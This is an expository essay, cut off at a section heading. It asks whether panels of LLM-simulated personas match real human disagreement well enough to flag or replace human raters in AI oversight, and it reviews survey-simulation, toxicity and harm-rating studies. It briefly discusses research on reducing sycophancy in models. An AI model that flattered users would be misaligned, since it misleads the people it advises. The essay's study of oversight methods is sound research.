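# Do simulated personas reproduce real human disagreement well enough to guide oversight?

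## What simulated personas are, and the two jobs proposed for them in oversight

A simulated persona is a description that a researcher or developer gives a language model so that it answers as a certain kind of person would, or from a certain point of view. Social scientists use personas to test survey questions before asking people. Some AI developers and researchers also propose using panels of personas for oversight, which means checking and correcting what an AI system produces. These proposals mostly concern outputs that people judge differently and that have no answer key.

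Simulated personas could judge a chatbot's reply before it is sent. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested five personas on an online comment complaining that "these people" have lost touch with reality and "are destroying everything we built". Some readers will see an attack on a group, and others ordinary political grumbling. Each persona was a copy of the same model, told to attend to a different concern. The copies that looked to harm and to community norms recommended removing the comment, while those that looked to free expression and to the law recommended keeping it. Human raters had also split over it, with a disagreement of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. They may have disagreed because they held different values, or because the comment doesn't make clear who "these people" are.

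Such splits are common in safety work. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The 104 annotators whose ratings were kept were all in the United States and varied in age, gender and ethnicity, and each rated every conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house experts and the majority of annotators disagreed on 34% of the conversations, mostly because the expert saw a danger where the majority saw none. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. Ratings varied most for requests of middling to high harm. One request that divided people asked which tools the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

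Ratings on this scale are expensive, so most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation, as Aroyo and colleagues note. That is too few to show how a varied public divides. Simulating a panel of five personas takes only five calls to a model.

### Three ways to build a persona

A demographic persona consists of attributes such as age, race, gender, education or party. The prompt may be as short as "Your race is Black" or "You are a conservative person". Both examples come from the 63 studies that *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed. Those studies used gender, age and race most often, and only 35% discussed whether their personas represented anyone in particular.

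Attributes like these give a model rather little information about any one reader. In Li and colleagues' harm ratings, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance, and about 7% when the analysis let traits interact. Features of the request explained 27%. The comparison somewhat favors request features, because the researchers chose requests that ranged from benign to plainly harmful, which made the ratings vary more between requests.

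A digital twin draws on detailed data about one real person and is meant to answer as that person would. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, made one for each of 1,271 residents of Baltimore City and Baltimore County, using the resident's demographic profile and answers to 258 earlier survey questions. A twin has a harder task than a demographic persona, and *AI YOU Town* (2026) adds that it must also follow the person's preferences as they change.

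However, more data does not guarantee a more accurate persona. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a model built personas from individual evaluators' past judgments. The personas' predictions of each evaluator's verdicts were not significantly more accurate than always guessing that evaluator's most common verdict.

A perspective persona represents a concern or a role rather than a group. The five personas in the opening case represent harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Researchers can check a demographic persona against the answers of the group it names, and a digital twin against the answers of one person. A perspective such as free expression has no set of respondents to compare with, so researchers must judge the persona by whether its verdicts are useful.

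### From a persona to an answer

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and then picking one. Researchers can therefore get a persona's answer to a multiple-choice question in two main ways. They can sample, letting the model pick an option and repeating the question if they want a range of answers. Or they can record the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and so on just before it names an option, which yields a whole distribution in one pass. Some researchers instead ask the model to write out the percentage of people who would choose each option.

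The method used to get a distribution of answers from a model can greatly affect how accurate that distribution is. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to each option were far from the stated bias, but strings of 30 flips and written percentages came much closer. The pattern was the same for opinions. For GPT-4, now an old model, the average distance from the answers of real groups was 0.55 with option probabilities, 0.28 with a string of 30 samples and 0.23 with written percentages, where 0 is a perfect match. Spreading the answers evenly over all the options gave 0.36, so GPT-4 did worse than a blind guess with option probabilities and better with the other two methods.

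*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of getting survey answers from a model, using ten models and 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. Making the model choose one of the listed options generally worked best for predicting individuals' answers, and having it write percentages worked best for matching the distribution of answers within a group. Any measure of how well personas match people therefore depends on both the model and the method used to get its answers.

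### An alarm or a substitute

One proposal is to use the panel as an alarm that sends an output to a human reviewer, a step known as escalation, when persona divergence is high. Persona divergence is how far the personas differ in their ratings of the same item. People still make the contested decisions. Wawer and Chudziak designed their panel for this job. They treat divergence as a sign that the verdict depends on the perspective in the prompt, without assuming that the personas disagree for the reasons people do.

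When a team uses personas as an alarm and can review 50 replies out of 1,000, the 50 with the highest persona divergence should include the ones that people dispute most. The ranking stays the same if the personas are all too harsh, or if they differ only a third as much as people do on every reply. The serious failure is when the personas all agree about a reply that divides people, because that reply goes out without review.

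The other proposal is to replace human feedback with personas' answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, did this in training to make models less likely to side with whoever is asking for advice. In one of their examples, a busy researcher asks whether to let an AI write conference reviews. The model lists other people with a stake in the matter, including the papers' authors, the area chair and the researcher's partner. It then simulates whether each of them, and the researcher, would accept or veto each candidate reply. Replies that everyone accepts count as better than replies that anyone vetoes, and the model trains on those pairs without human labels.

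Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are not trying to represent a population, so their method only needs to produce better advice. Personas must meet a higher standard when they replace pluralistic feedback, which means judgments from people of different groups and values, collected without averaging away the differences. The personas then need to give the right answers for each group, because no person corrects them afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tests demographic personas as judges of text and warns against treating them as a replacement for recruiting annotators from the groups concerned.

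### Four things that can match

Personas can match people on the overall average, the group gap (the difference between two groups' average answers), the spread of answers within a group, and which items people disagree about. Matching on one of these is little guarantee of matching on the others. The table shows invented ratings of a single reply, from 1 for "not offensive" to 5 for "very offensive".

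| | Group A | Group B | Overall average | Group gap | Standard deviation within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Persona panel X | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Persona panel Y | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Both panels get the overall average right. Panel X also has the right spread but shows no gap between the groups, an extreme case of gap compression. Panel Y has the right gap but makes the members of each group identical, which is called flattening. A panel that put group A at 1 and group B at 5 would also average 3, but it would double the gap, which is called gap exaggeration.

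Finding disputed items requires comparing several replies. Suppose human ratings of three replies have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. A simulated panel with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 understates the disagreement on every reply but still ranks the replies correctly, so it would be good at flagging disputed replies for review but poor at standing in for human raters. A panel with standard deviations of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2 matches the average human disagreement exactly, but it would send reviewers to the reply people agree on most.

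In the Baltimore study, simulated residents matched real ones much better on some comparisons than on others. Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions for 22 new questions before the 2026 survey went out, then compared the order of the questions under simulated and human answers. On their measure, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The simulated residents scored 0.71 when the researchers ranked questions by average answer, 0.88 when they ranked them by the gap between city and county, and 0.08 when they ranked them by the gap between conservatives and liberals. The choice of questions may partly explain the last score, because most dealt with everyday matters such as windows, travel and local businesses, on which conservatives and liberals barely differed. Two random halves of the human sample scored only 0.35 against each other on that ranking.

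Two halves of the human sample ordered the questions by variance almost identically (0.92), but the simulated residents scored only 0.31, below the threshold set in advance. Their answers also varied less overall, with an average variance of 0.06 against 0.10 for people. Ranking questions by variance is the closest the study comes to testing personas as an alarm, although it used survey questions rather than chatbot replies, and nobody had designed the simulated residents to bring out disputes.

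Other studies also find too little spread in simulated answers. In one dataset in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the median standard deviation of simulated answers was 0.49 times the human figure. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2, an old model, personas based on the profiles of the six people who had labelled a set of tweets about Brexit for hate speech. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the people scored 0.35 and the personas scored between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. These results are strong evidence against using personas as a substitute for people. They don't settle whether personas could serve as an alarm, because a panel that agrees too much overall can still disagree on the same items that people do.

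### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

An average doesn't show spread, so a fair test of a substitute has to compare whole distributions. Occhipinti and colleagues use the earth mover's distance (EMD), which treats each set of answers as a pile of earth laid out along the rating scale and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move, so moving a rating from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive" adds four times as much to the distance as moving it to the next point.

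For a five-point scale, let P₁ be the share of the first group's answers at the lowest point, P₂ the share at the lowest two points, and so on, with Q₁ to Q₄ for the second group. Then

EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

The largest possible EMD is 4, when one group is entirely at one end of the scale and the other is entirely at the opposite end. The similarity score, s = 1 − EMD/4, runs from 0 for opposite extremes to 1 for identical distributions.

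Their worked example is a profane Reddit comment about laws that restrict what women may do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was on a five-point scale. From the mildest rating to the most severe, the number of men who chose each was (0, 2, 2, 0, 0), and the number of women was (2, 0, 1, 0, 1). If the ratings are scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, both groups average 0.375, so comparing averages would show no difference between them.

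The running shares are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to an EMD of 1.0, so s is 0.75. The men cluster around the lower middle of the scale, while some women find nothing offensive and others find a good deal offensive.

Occhipinti and colleagues then had Llama 70B, an openly available model, rate the comment under a man's profile and under a woman's, and took its answers from the probabilities it gave each option. Under the man's profile, the model put most of its probability on the second and third points of the scale and scored 0.91 against the real men. Under the woman's profile, it put 84% on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67 against the real women. An even 20% on each option would have scored 0.85 against the same women, and the man's profile scores about 0.80, so both fit the women better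 than the woman's profile does. One comment is weak evidence about the model, though, because each group has only four people and a single annotator moving one step can shift s by 0.06.

The example also shows how the two jobs differ. The profiles' average ratings are 0.36 for the man and 0.05 for the woman, a gap of 0.31, while the real groups' averages do not differ. An alarm built on these two profiles might well flag the comment, and people do disagree about it, though the sharpest disagreement is among the women rather than between women and men. That mistake about who disagrees would not matter to a reviewer who received the comment. But a developer who used the woman profile in place of real women would record that women almost all consider the comment harmless, when one of the four women gave it the most severe rating on the scale.

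## The case that personas can represent groups of people

Defenders of personas argue that describing a speaker in the prompt should bring out the answers that people of that kind tend to give. Language models learn from text written by a vast number of people who disagree with each other, and to predict that text well, a model has to predict that a retired farmer and a college student will finish the same sentence differently. Researchers could then use personas to learn the views of groups that are slow and expensive to recruit.

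### Silicon samples of American voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, tested this idea on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, each tied to a kind of speaker, and that researchers could use them. Most researchers at the time treated bias in a language model as a single fault to remove. Argyle and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in human groups. They did not expect GPT-3 to reproduce any one person's answers.

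They proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity:

- People can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can work out from an answer what kind of person supposedly gave it.
- The answers fit the form, tone and content of the description in the prompt.
- Background, attitudes and behavior go together in the simulated answers as they do in human data.

Argyle and colleagues set no pass marks. They asked instead for repeated support across different groups, measures and datasets.

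GPT-3 learned largely from internet text, and the people who write online are not a fair sample of voters. To correct for this, Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling. They wrote a short first-person profile for each real respondent to a survey, had GPT-3 answer under each profile, and combined the answers. If V is a vote and B is a profile, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all profiles

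Silicon sampling takes P(B), the mix of people in the population, from a survey and uses the model only for P(V | B), the way people with a given profile vote. It can therefore fix an unrepresentative mix of people, but not a model that is wrong about how a group votes.

In an earlier survey, people listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. One test had GPT-3 write lists using profiles that matched those people, and 2,873 people then judged lists from both sources. They thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

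Another test gave GPT-3 profiles of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a major academic survey, and compared its predicted votes with the respondents' votes. Each profile listed eight to ten facts, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party.

| Election | Republican share, people | Republican share, GPT-3 | Same vote as the matching person | Same vote, independents only |
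|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model could not have memorized the 2020 votes. But a person's party and ideology are nearly enough to predict their vote. The model's predictions matched strong partisans' votes 97% of the time, and for independents in 2020 they were little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents especially hard to predict.

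They then set a harder task, giving GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's survey answers and asking for the twelfth. The associations between answers were on average 0.026 weaker than in the human data, on a scale from 0 to 1, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average.

Silicon sampling requires a profile of every respondent, which researchers don't have before they run a survey. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, used only group totals, such as the shares of women and of Republicans. They made 5,441 imaginary voters by drawing each of eight attributes at random from those totals, then had GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, answer for them. Over ten runs, an average of 57.4% chose Joe Biden for president in 2020, compared with 58.9% of the real respondents.

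Although the overall totals matched closely, the simulation made errors within groups. In the simulation, 99.96% of Democrats chose Biden and 99.2% of Republicans chose Donald Trump, but real partisans were less uniform. Of ten other topics, the simulated answers matched the real distribution only on income inequality. On same-sex marriage, the simulation reversed the gap between groups: about 70% of white respondents and 57% of Black respondents approved, compared with 77% of simulated white respondents and 96% of simulated Black respondents. Sun and colleagues suspect that training GPT-3.5 to avoid harmful answers had overridden the profiles on sensitive topics. If so, a model without that training might do better.

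### Giving the model more about the person

In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that a base model, which is trained only to predict text, keeps the mixture of voices in its training text. Kang argues that instruction tuning, which further trains the model to follow instructions and please users, narrows this mixture to the voice of a helpful assistant. If Kang is right, much of the reported failure of simulated people comes from using instruction-tuned models instead of base models.

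In one of Kang's examples, a travel-planning exercise, the simulated traveler had a private list of wishes. The assistant opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human traveler and the base model both said they were fine. The instruction-tuned model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating and Covid precautions.

A base model continues text rather than following instructions, so the persona has to come from the text before the question. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) describes one way to supply it. Researchers have a base model answer "Tell me about yourself" thousands of times, inventing a life story each time. In one, a person in their 60s recalls growing up hungry in the backwoods with a mother who couldn't resist buying roses. The researchers then ask each narrator demographic questions, choose the narrators who best match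 the people in a real survey, and ask those narrators the survey questions.

Kang reports results for this method on a Pew Research Center survey about food and medicine. With the base version of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, the average earth mover's distance from the human answers was 0.227 with backstories and 0.254 with a plain biography listing the same kinds of traits. Two random halves of the human sample were only 0.057 apart. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.413 with backstories, so using a base model mattered far more than using backstories. With Mixtral, another base model, plain biographies came closer to the human answers than these backstories did on two of three surveys.

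*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the backstories into long interviews and uses a second model to reject inconsistent answers. The personas are meant to answer as members of a group would, not as outsiders imagine them. Partisans are a good test because they tend to misjudge the other side, so a convincing simulated Democrat should be wrong about Republicans in the way real Democrats are. Kang reports that the longer backstories improved the match with human answers to questions about the other party by 87%.

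Invented narrators have no real counterparts, so researchers can check them only as a group. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) instead built digital twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, covering their life story and views on current issues. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

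The second round matters because people don't always give the same answer twice, and a twin can hardly be expected to predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. In the first version of the study, the interview-based twins scored an often-quoted 85%, against about 70% for demographic personas. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that these figures give the twins' accuracy as a percentage of people's own consistency, not the percentage of answers the twins got right.

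The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and reports both the twins' accuracy and the participants' consistency on the General Social Survey. The last column below shows each accuracy divided by the participants' consistency.

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Accuracy | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
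| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A score of 76% is barely better than that of a prediction that ignores who the person is. Together, the interviews and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between demographic personas and people's own consistency. They also made accuracy more even across political ideologies. The difference between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, the same as the difference in people's own consistency.

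The richer twins also gave a better picture of the sample as a whole. The standard deviation of answers was 0.70 times the human figure with demographic personas and 0.87 times with interviews and surveys. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, closer to the 0.26 found among real people. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions, and the richer data closed a median of 53.5% of the gap but eliminated none of them. The richer data didn't help with the economic games, where the twins predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did.

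Park and colleagues do not claim that their twins can replace people. Five of them founded or hold shares in companies that simulate human behavior, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed. The main limitation for oversight is that someone must interview real people first. Each participant received $60 for the interview and first round of tasks, which is worth paying only if a team will consult the twins many times.

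The simpler task of predicting which way groups differ may not require interviews. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a system that uses no interviews got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics and 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples in the prompt. The questions came from survey series that the system had trained on, so the result is weaker evidence for unfamiliar topics.

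### Estimating a group's view instead of playing its members

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) defend the use of models by changing the task. They ask a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than asking it to answer as a woman would. The correct answer is the average judgment of all women, which nobody can observe directly. A handful of recruited women and a model both give only estimates of it, so the choice between them depends on which estimate has the smaller error.

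Suppose n raters each estimate the group's average and a researcher takes the mean of their estimates. Let μ be the bias, the amount by which such estimates are too high or too low on average. Let V be the variance of a single estimate around its own average, and ρ the correlation between two raters' errors. The variance of the mean combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρV, and divides the total by n²:

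[nV + n(n − 1)ρV] / n² = V[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error:

Error = μ² + V[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

More raters shrink only the last part, (1 − ρ)/n. However many there are, an error of μ² + ρV remains.

Individual people's estimates vary a lot, so the variance V is large and averaging in the first few extra raters helps greatly. Copies of one model give nearly the same estimate every time, so V is tiny and averaging them barely reduces the error, because the bias they share remains. Amin and colleagues note that this can happen even if the copies' random errors aren't highly correlated.

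The table applies the formula to invented numbers for a comment that 60% of a group finds toxic. The group's members rate the comment for themselves (μ = 0, V = 0.24, ρ = 0). Other people guess the percentage (μ = −0.20, V = 0.08, ρ = 0.2), and so do copies of a model (μ = 0.22, V = 0.001, ρ = 0).

| Source of the estimate | Error with 1 | Error with 5 | Error with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members rating for themselves | 0.240 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
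| People guessing | 0.120 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| Copies of one model | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.048 |

In this example, one call to the model is about as accurate as ratings from five members of the group, but its estimate is typically 22 percentage points off. Matching a few raters is a weak test, because a few yes-or-no ratings give a poor estimate of what a whole group thinks.

Amin and colleagues also suggest why people guess badly about groups they don't belong to. A man estimating how women would judge a remark may know too few of the women who would object, and may also apply his own higher threshold for offense. Both errors push his estimate down. If each error is 10 percentage points, the total is 20 points, and the squared error is 0.04, twice what it would be if the two errors were squared separately and added (0.02). In a model, a poor picture of the group comes mainly from gaps in the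 training text, while errors in turning that picture into a number come more from later training. Amin and colleagues argue that these errors are less likely to push the estimate in the same direction, but they have only indirect evidence for this.

### How the estimates compared with human raters

To test the argument, Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments that about 55 women and 55 men had each rated according to their own opinions. They added ratings from about 15 non-binary people per comment. Separate participants and models then estimated what percentage of each group would call a comment toxic.

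A single estimate from any of three GPT models had a lower error than a single human guess for all three groups. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. This is useful in practice because few annotation projects have that many raters from any one group. However, some models did worse than the human guessers.

People guessed the judgments of other groups less accurately than those of their own. Error increased most when women guessed men's judgments, and less when men guessed women's. Defenders of personas can fairly say that asking available raters to imagine other people's reactions has some of the same problems as asking a model.

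Letting the models reason at length before answering often made their estimates worse. For example, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment that included the words "MEN ARE TRASH", and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic. Of the non-binary people asked, 89% did. Amin and colleagues found that models that reasoned tended to judge whether a comment met a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would object to it.

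They also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For Gemma 3 12B, instruction tuning raised the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098 but cut the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001. The base model's lower bias partly supports Kang, but the instruction-tuned models had lower total error for a single estimate. A base model is likely to be better only when a researcher can average many answers from it.

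Amin and colleagues say people remain the better source for small, close-knit groups and for groups that appear rarely or mostly as stereotypes in training text. On the DICES conversations, all 16 models they compared became less accurate as the group narrowed from college graduates to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. But several models were more accurate about young men with little education than about young people in general. Amin and colleagues add that some decisions call for the people affected to take part, however accurate a model's estimate is.

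A model can also have a low error without predicting how groups differ, if it gives a sensible estimate for everyone. Amin and colleagues therefore checked whether the estimated gap between two groups correlated with the real gap across comments. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 for people guessing about their own group and 0.34 for the best model, a difference that could be due to chance. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for the people guessing and below 0.08 for three of the models. Even the human correlations are low, partly because 15 ratings per comment are too few to measure non-binary people's views precisely. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, a sample of 15 will typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

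This method estimates only a group's average, but for a yes-or-no judgment the average also determines the spread. If a share p of the group says yes, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when opinion is split evenly. A team could therefore use the estimates to flag judgments where the estimated share is close to half. This doesn't work on a five-point scale, where the average doesn't determine the spread.

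### What to expect if the defenders are right

Defenders predict that for large groups and widely discussed topics, personas will usually get the direction of a difference between groups right and come reasonably close on its size. They expect worse results for independents, small minorities and narrow combinations of traits, so errors there would be only weak evidence against their case, while frequent errors about men and women, or about Democrats and Republicans, would be strong evidence against it.

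The spread of answers within groups should be closer to the human spread when researchers use base models or give the model detailed information about real people. If personas built in these ways are still much too alike, instruction tuning and thin profiles can't fully explain the similarity.

A model's estimates are likely to compare well with those of a few human raters but to be less accurate than those of several dozen. A developer who wants to replace a large, varied panel with a model therefore needs stronger evidence than one who would otherwise hire three people.

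## The case that personas distort the groups they are meant to represent

Critics of personas accept that a model can often guess what most members of a group think, but they argue that its mistakes follow a pattern. When a prompt names a group, they say, the model tends to repeat outsiders' ideas about that group, and much the same ideas every time. Collecting more simulated answers does not fix either problem.

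Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) give the fullest version of this argument in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They attribute the distortion to how developers train models and how researchers write persona prompts.

### Why a model might get a group wrong

Text on the internet seldom says who wrote it. A blind woman's post about immigration probably won't mention that she is blind, so a model that learns from the post can't connect her opinion with blindness. The words "a blind person" appear mostly in text about blind people, and sighted people write much of that text. A model that speaks as a member of a group is therefore likely to sound like an outsider imitating one, a problem Wang and colleagues call misportrayal. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on not being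 able to see the crowds at the border.

This argument is weaker when the prompt resembles text in which people introduce themselves. The first-person profiles that Argyle and colleagues wrote and the life stories that Kang describes both resemble such text.

Wang and colleagues also argue that training rewards a model for producing the likeliest text, which favors a group's typical answer over the full range of its answers. This is their explanation for flattening. But the standard training loss, cross-entropy, does not reward a model for ignoring minorities. Suppose 70% of a group's texts support a policy and 30% oppose it. If a model gives support a probability of q, its average loss is

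Loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.61 when q is 0.7 and 1.39 when q is 0.99, so a model that is too sure of the majority view does worse. By contrast, a model trained to write answers that people rate highly can score well by giving the same popular answer every time. Wang and colleagues suspect that such training made the GPT models in their study especially uniform. They tested no base models, so their results can't show whether flattening starts with learning to predict text or with later training.

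Wang and colleagues' remaining concern is that the prompt essentializes identity. "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America" gives the model only race, gender and country, so it has to treat them as the source of the speaker's views. GPT-4 opened some answers with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" when answering as a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man.

### Comparing models with insiders and outsiders

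To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. In July and August 2023, the researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna the same questions. Developers have since replaced all four models. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 answers per question from each group of participants and each model.

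Participants and models answered questions in free text. One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today, and others were about political issues on which the groups were likely to differ.

The researchers deleted words that named the identity and converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each model answer, they found the closest answer from a real member of the group and the closest imitation by an outsider, then tested which was nearer on average. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, such as how many words the answers shared. With six measures and four models, they made 24 comparisons per question.

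When asked about life in America, the White persona was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In the 48 comparisons for each group on two political questions, models sounded more like outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely write about being White, so others write much of the text that mentions it. If so, misportrayal can affect large and well-documented groups too.

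These counts overstate the independent evidence because all six measures use the same answers. They also show how often a difference was statistically reliable, but not how large it was.

Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal in the tasks most relevant to oversight, in which people and models explained whether short messages were toxic and rewrote text more positively. Identity made little difference to the answers, so the personas had little to distort. The study used only a few messages, but these tasks are closer to reviewing a chatbot's reply than writing an essay about being non-binary is. The researchers accept that personas may be justified for some labelling work that would cost too much to do by hand.

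The evidence of flattening was more consistent. On nearly every measure, for nearly every identity and model, 100 simulated answers varied less than 100 human ones. When the researchers placed the answers on five-point scales, those from the two GPT models tended to cover only three points. Models speaking as non-binary people often described others ignoring their pronouns. One real participant explained that they used both "he/him" and "they/them", which the simulated answers did not mention.

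### Remedies, and whether newer models need them

Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because names appear beside people's own writing more often than labels do. This often brought Black personas' answers closer to those of real Black participants, though not for Black men on Llama 2. It helped White personas less.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not restore the variety found in human answers. At the highest setting tested, GPT-4 wrote nonsense. Its vocabulary was then more varied than people's, but its answers were still no more varied in meaning.

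Personas worked better when the researchers wanted a wide range of ideas and did not need to represent anyone. In one task, which was to list the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities, personas built from short biographies, personality types or star signs produced at least as wide a range of answers as demographic personas. A team that wants its panel to raise different concerns may therefore not need to mention race or gender.

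In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested names again on five open models from 2024 and 2025, using 15 combinations of race and gender. The models wrote the most stereotyped self-descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. Hispanic personas also answered English prompts in other languages up to 10.5% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. Using a name, or presenting the persona's details as answers in an interview, reduced both problems.

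Personas that described themselves in less stereotyped ways did not always give more accurate opinions. On survey questions, the best model's average distance from real groups' answers was 0.14 with either a plain label or a name, and 0.12 when the label appeared in an interview. Random answers scored 0.25. Names can also mislead a model. One model took "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" for a man from Paris, although the researchers had chosen the surname to suggest a Black American.

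Lutz and colleagues found no sign that size alone helps models avoid the mistakes Wang and colleagues describe. The smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, did best, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B matched survey answers worse than random guessing did. Part of that failure may come from using the probabilities a model assigns to each answer option, a method that also made GPT-4 look worse than a blind guess in the study by Meister and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases, yet it was good at identifying the majority opinion.

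### How researchers measure caricature

A persona can be recognizable without being a caricature, since people in different groups do sometimes say different things. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) therefore treat a model's writing as caricature only if it is distinguishable from what the model writes for an unspecified "person" and also exaggerates the traits the model associates with the persona.

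For the first feature, they have a model write 100 posts on a topic as the persona and 100 as a "person". They train a classifier on 80% of the posts and measure how often it labels the rest correctly. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

For the second, they compare the persona's posts with two extremes: posts by a "person" about the topic, and posts by the persona with no topic given. They find the words that distinguish the two extremes and use them to draw a line in meaning from "about the topic" to "about the persona". If c is the average similarity of a set of posts to the persona end of that line, then

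Exaggeration = (c for persona on topic − c for person on topic) / (c for persona with no topic − c for person on topic)

As an invented example, suppose c is −0.2 for a "person" writing about health, 0.3 for a non-binary persona with no topic, and 0.1 for the same persona writing about health. The score is (0.1 − (−0.2)) / (0.3 − (−0.2)) = 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. At 0, the persona would write about health as a "person" does, and at 1 it would write as if it had been given no topic.

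Cheng and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 with 15 personas. In simulated forum posts, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. Given the topic "computers and electronics", the non-binary persona wrote about identity and activism, while the persona labelled only "person" wrote about computers. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced the most caricature, and specific ones produced much less. A panel judging a particular reply has a specific topic, so it may be less prone to caricature than these posts suggest.

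The method compares a model's output only with other output from the same model, so the score can't show whether a persona mentions its identity too often. Real non-binary people might also mention theirs more often than the model's "person" does. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. GPT-4's simulated women scored low, but one of them praised her new vacuum cleaner when she could have written about anything.

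### When a model also writes the personas

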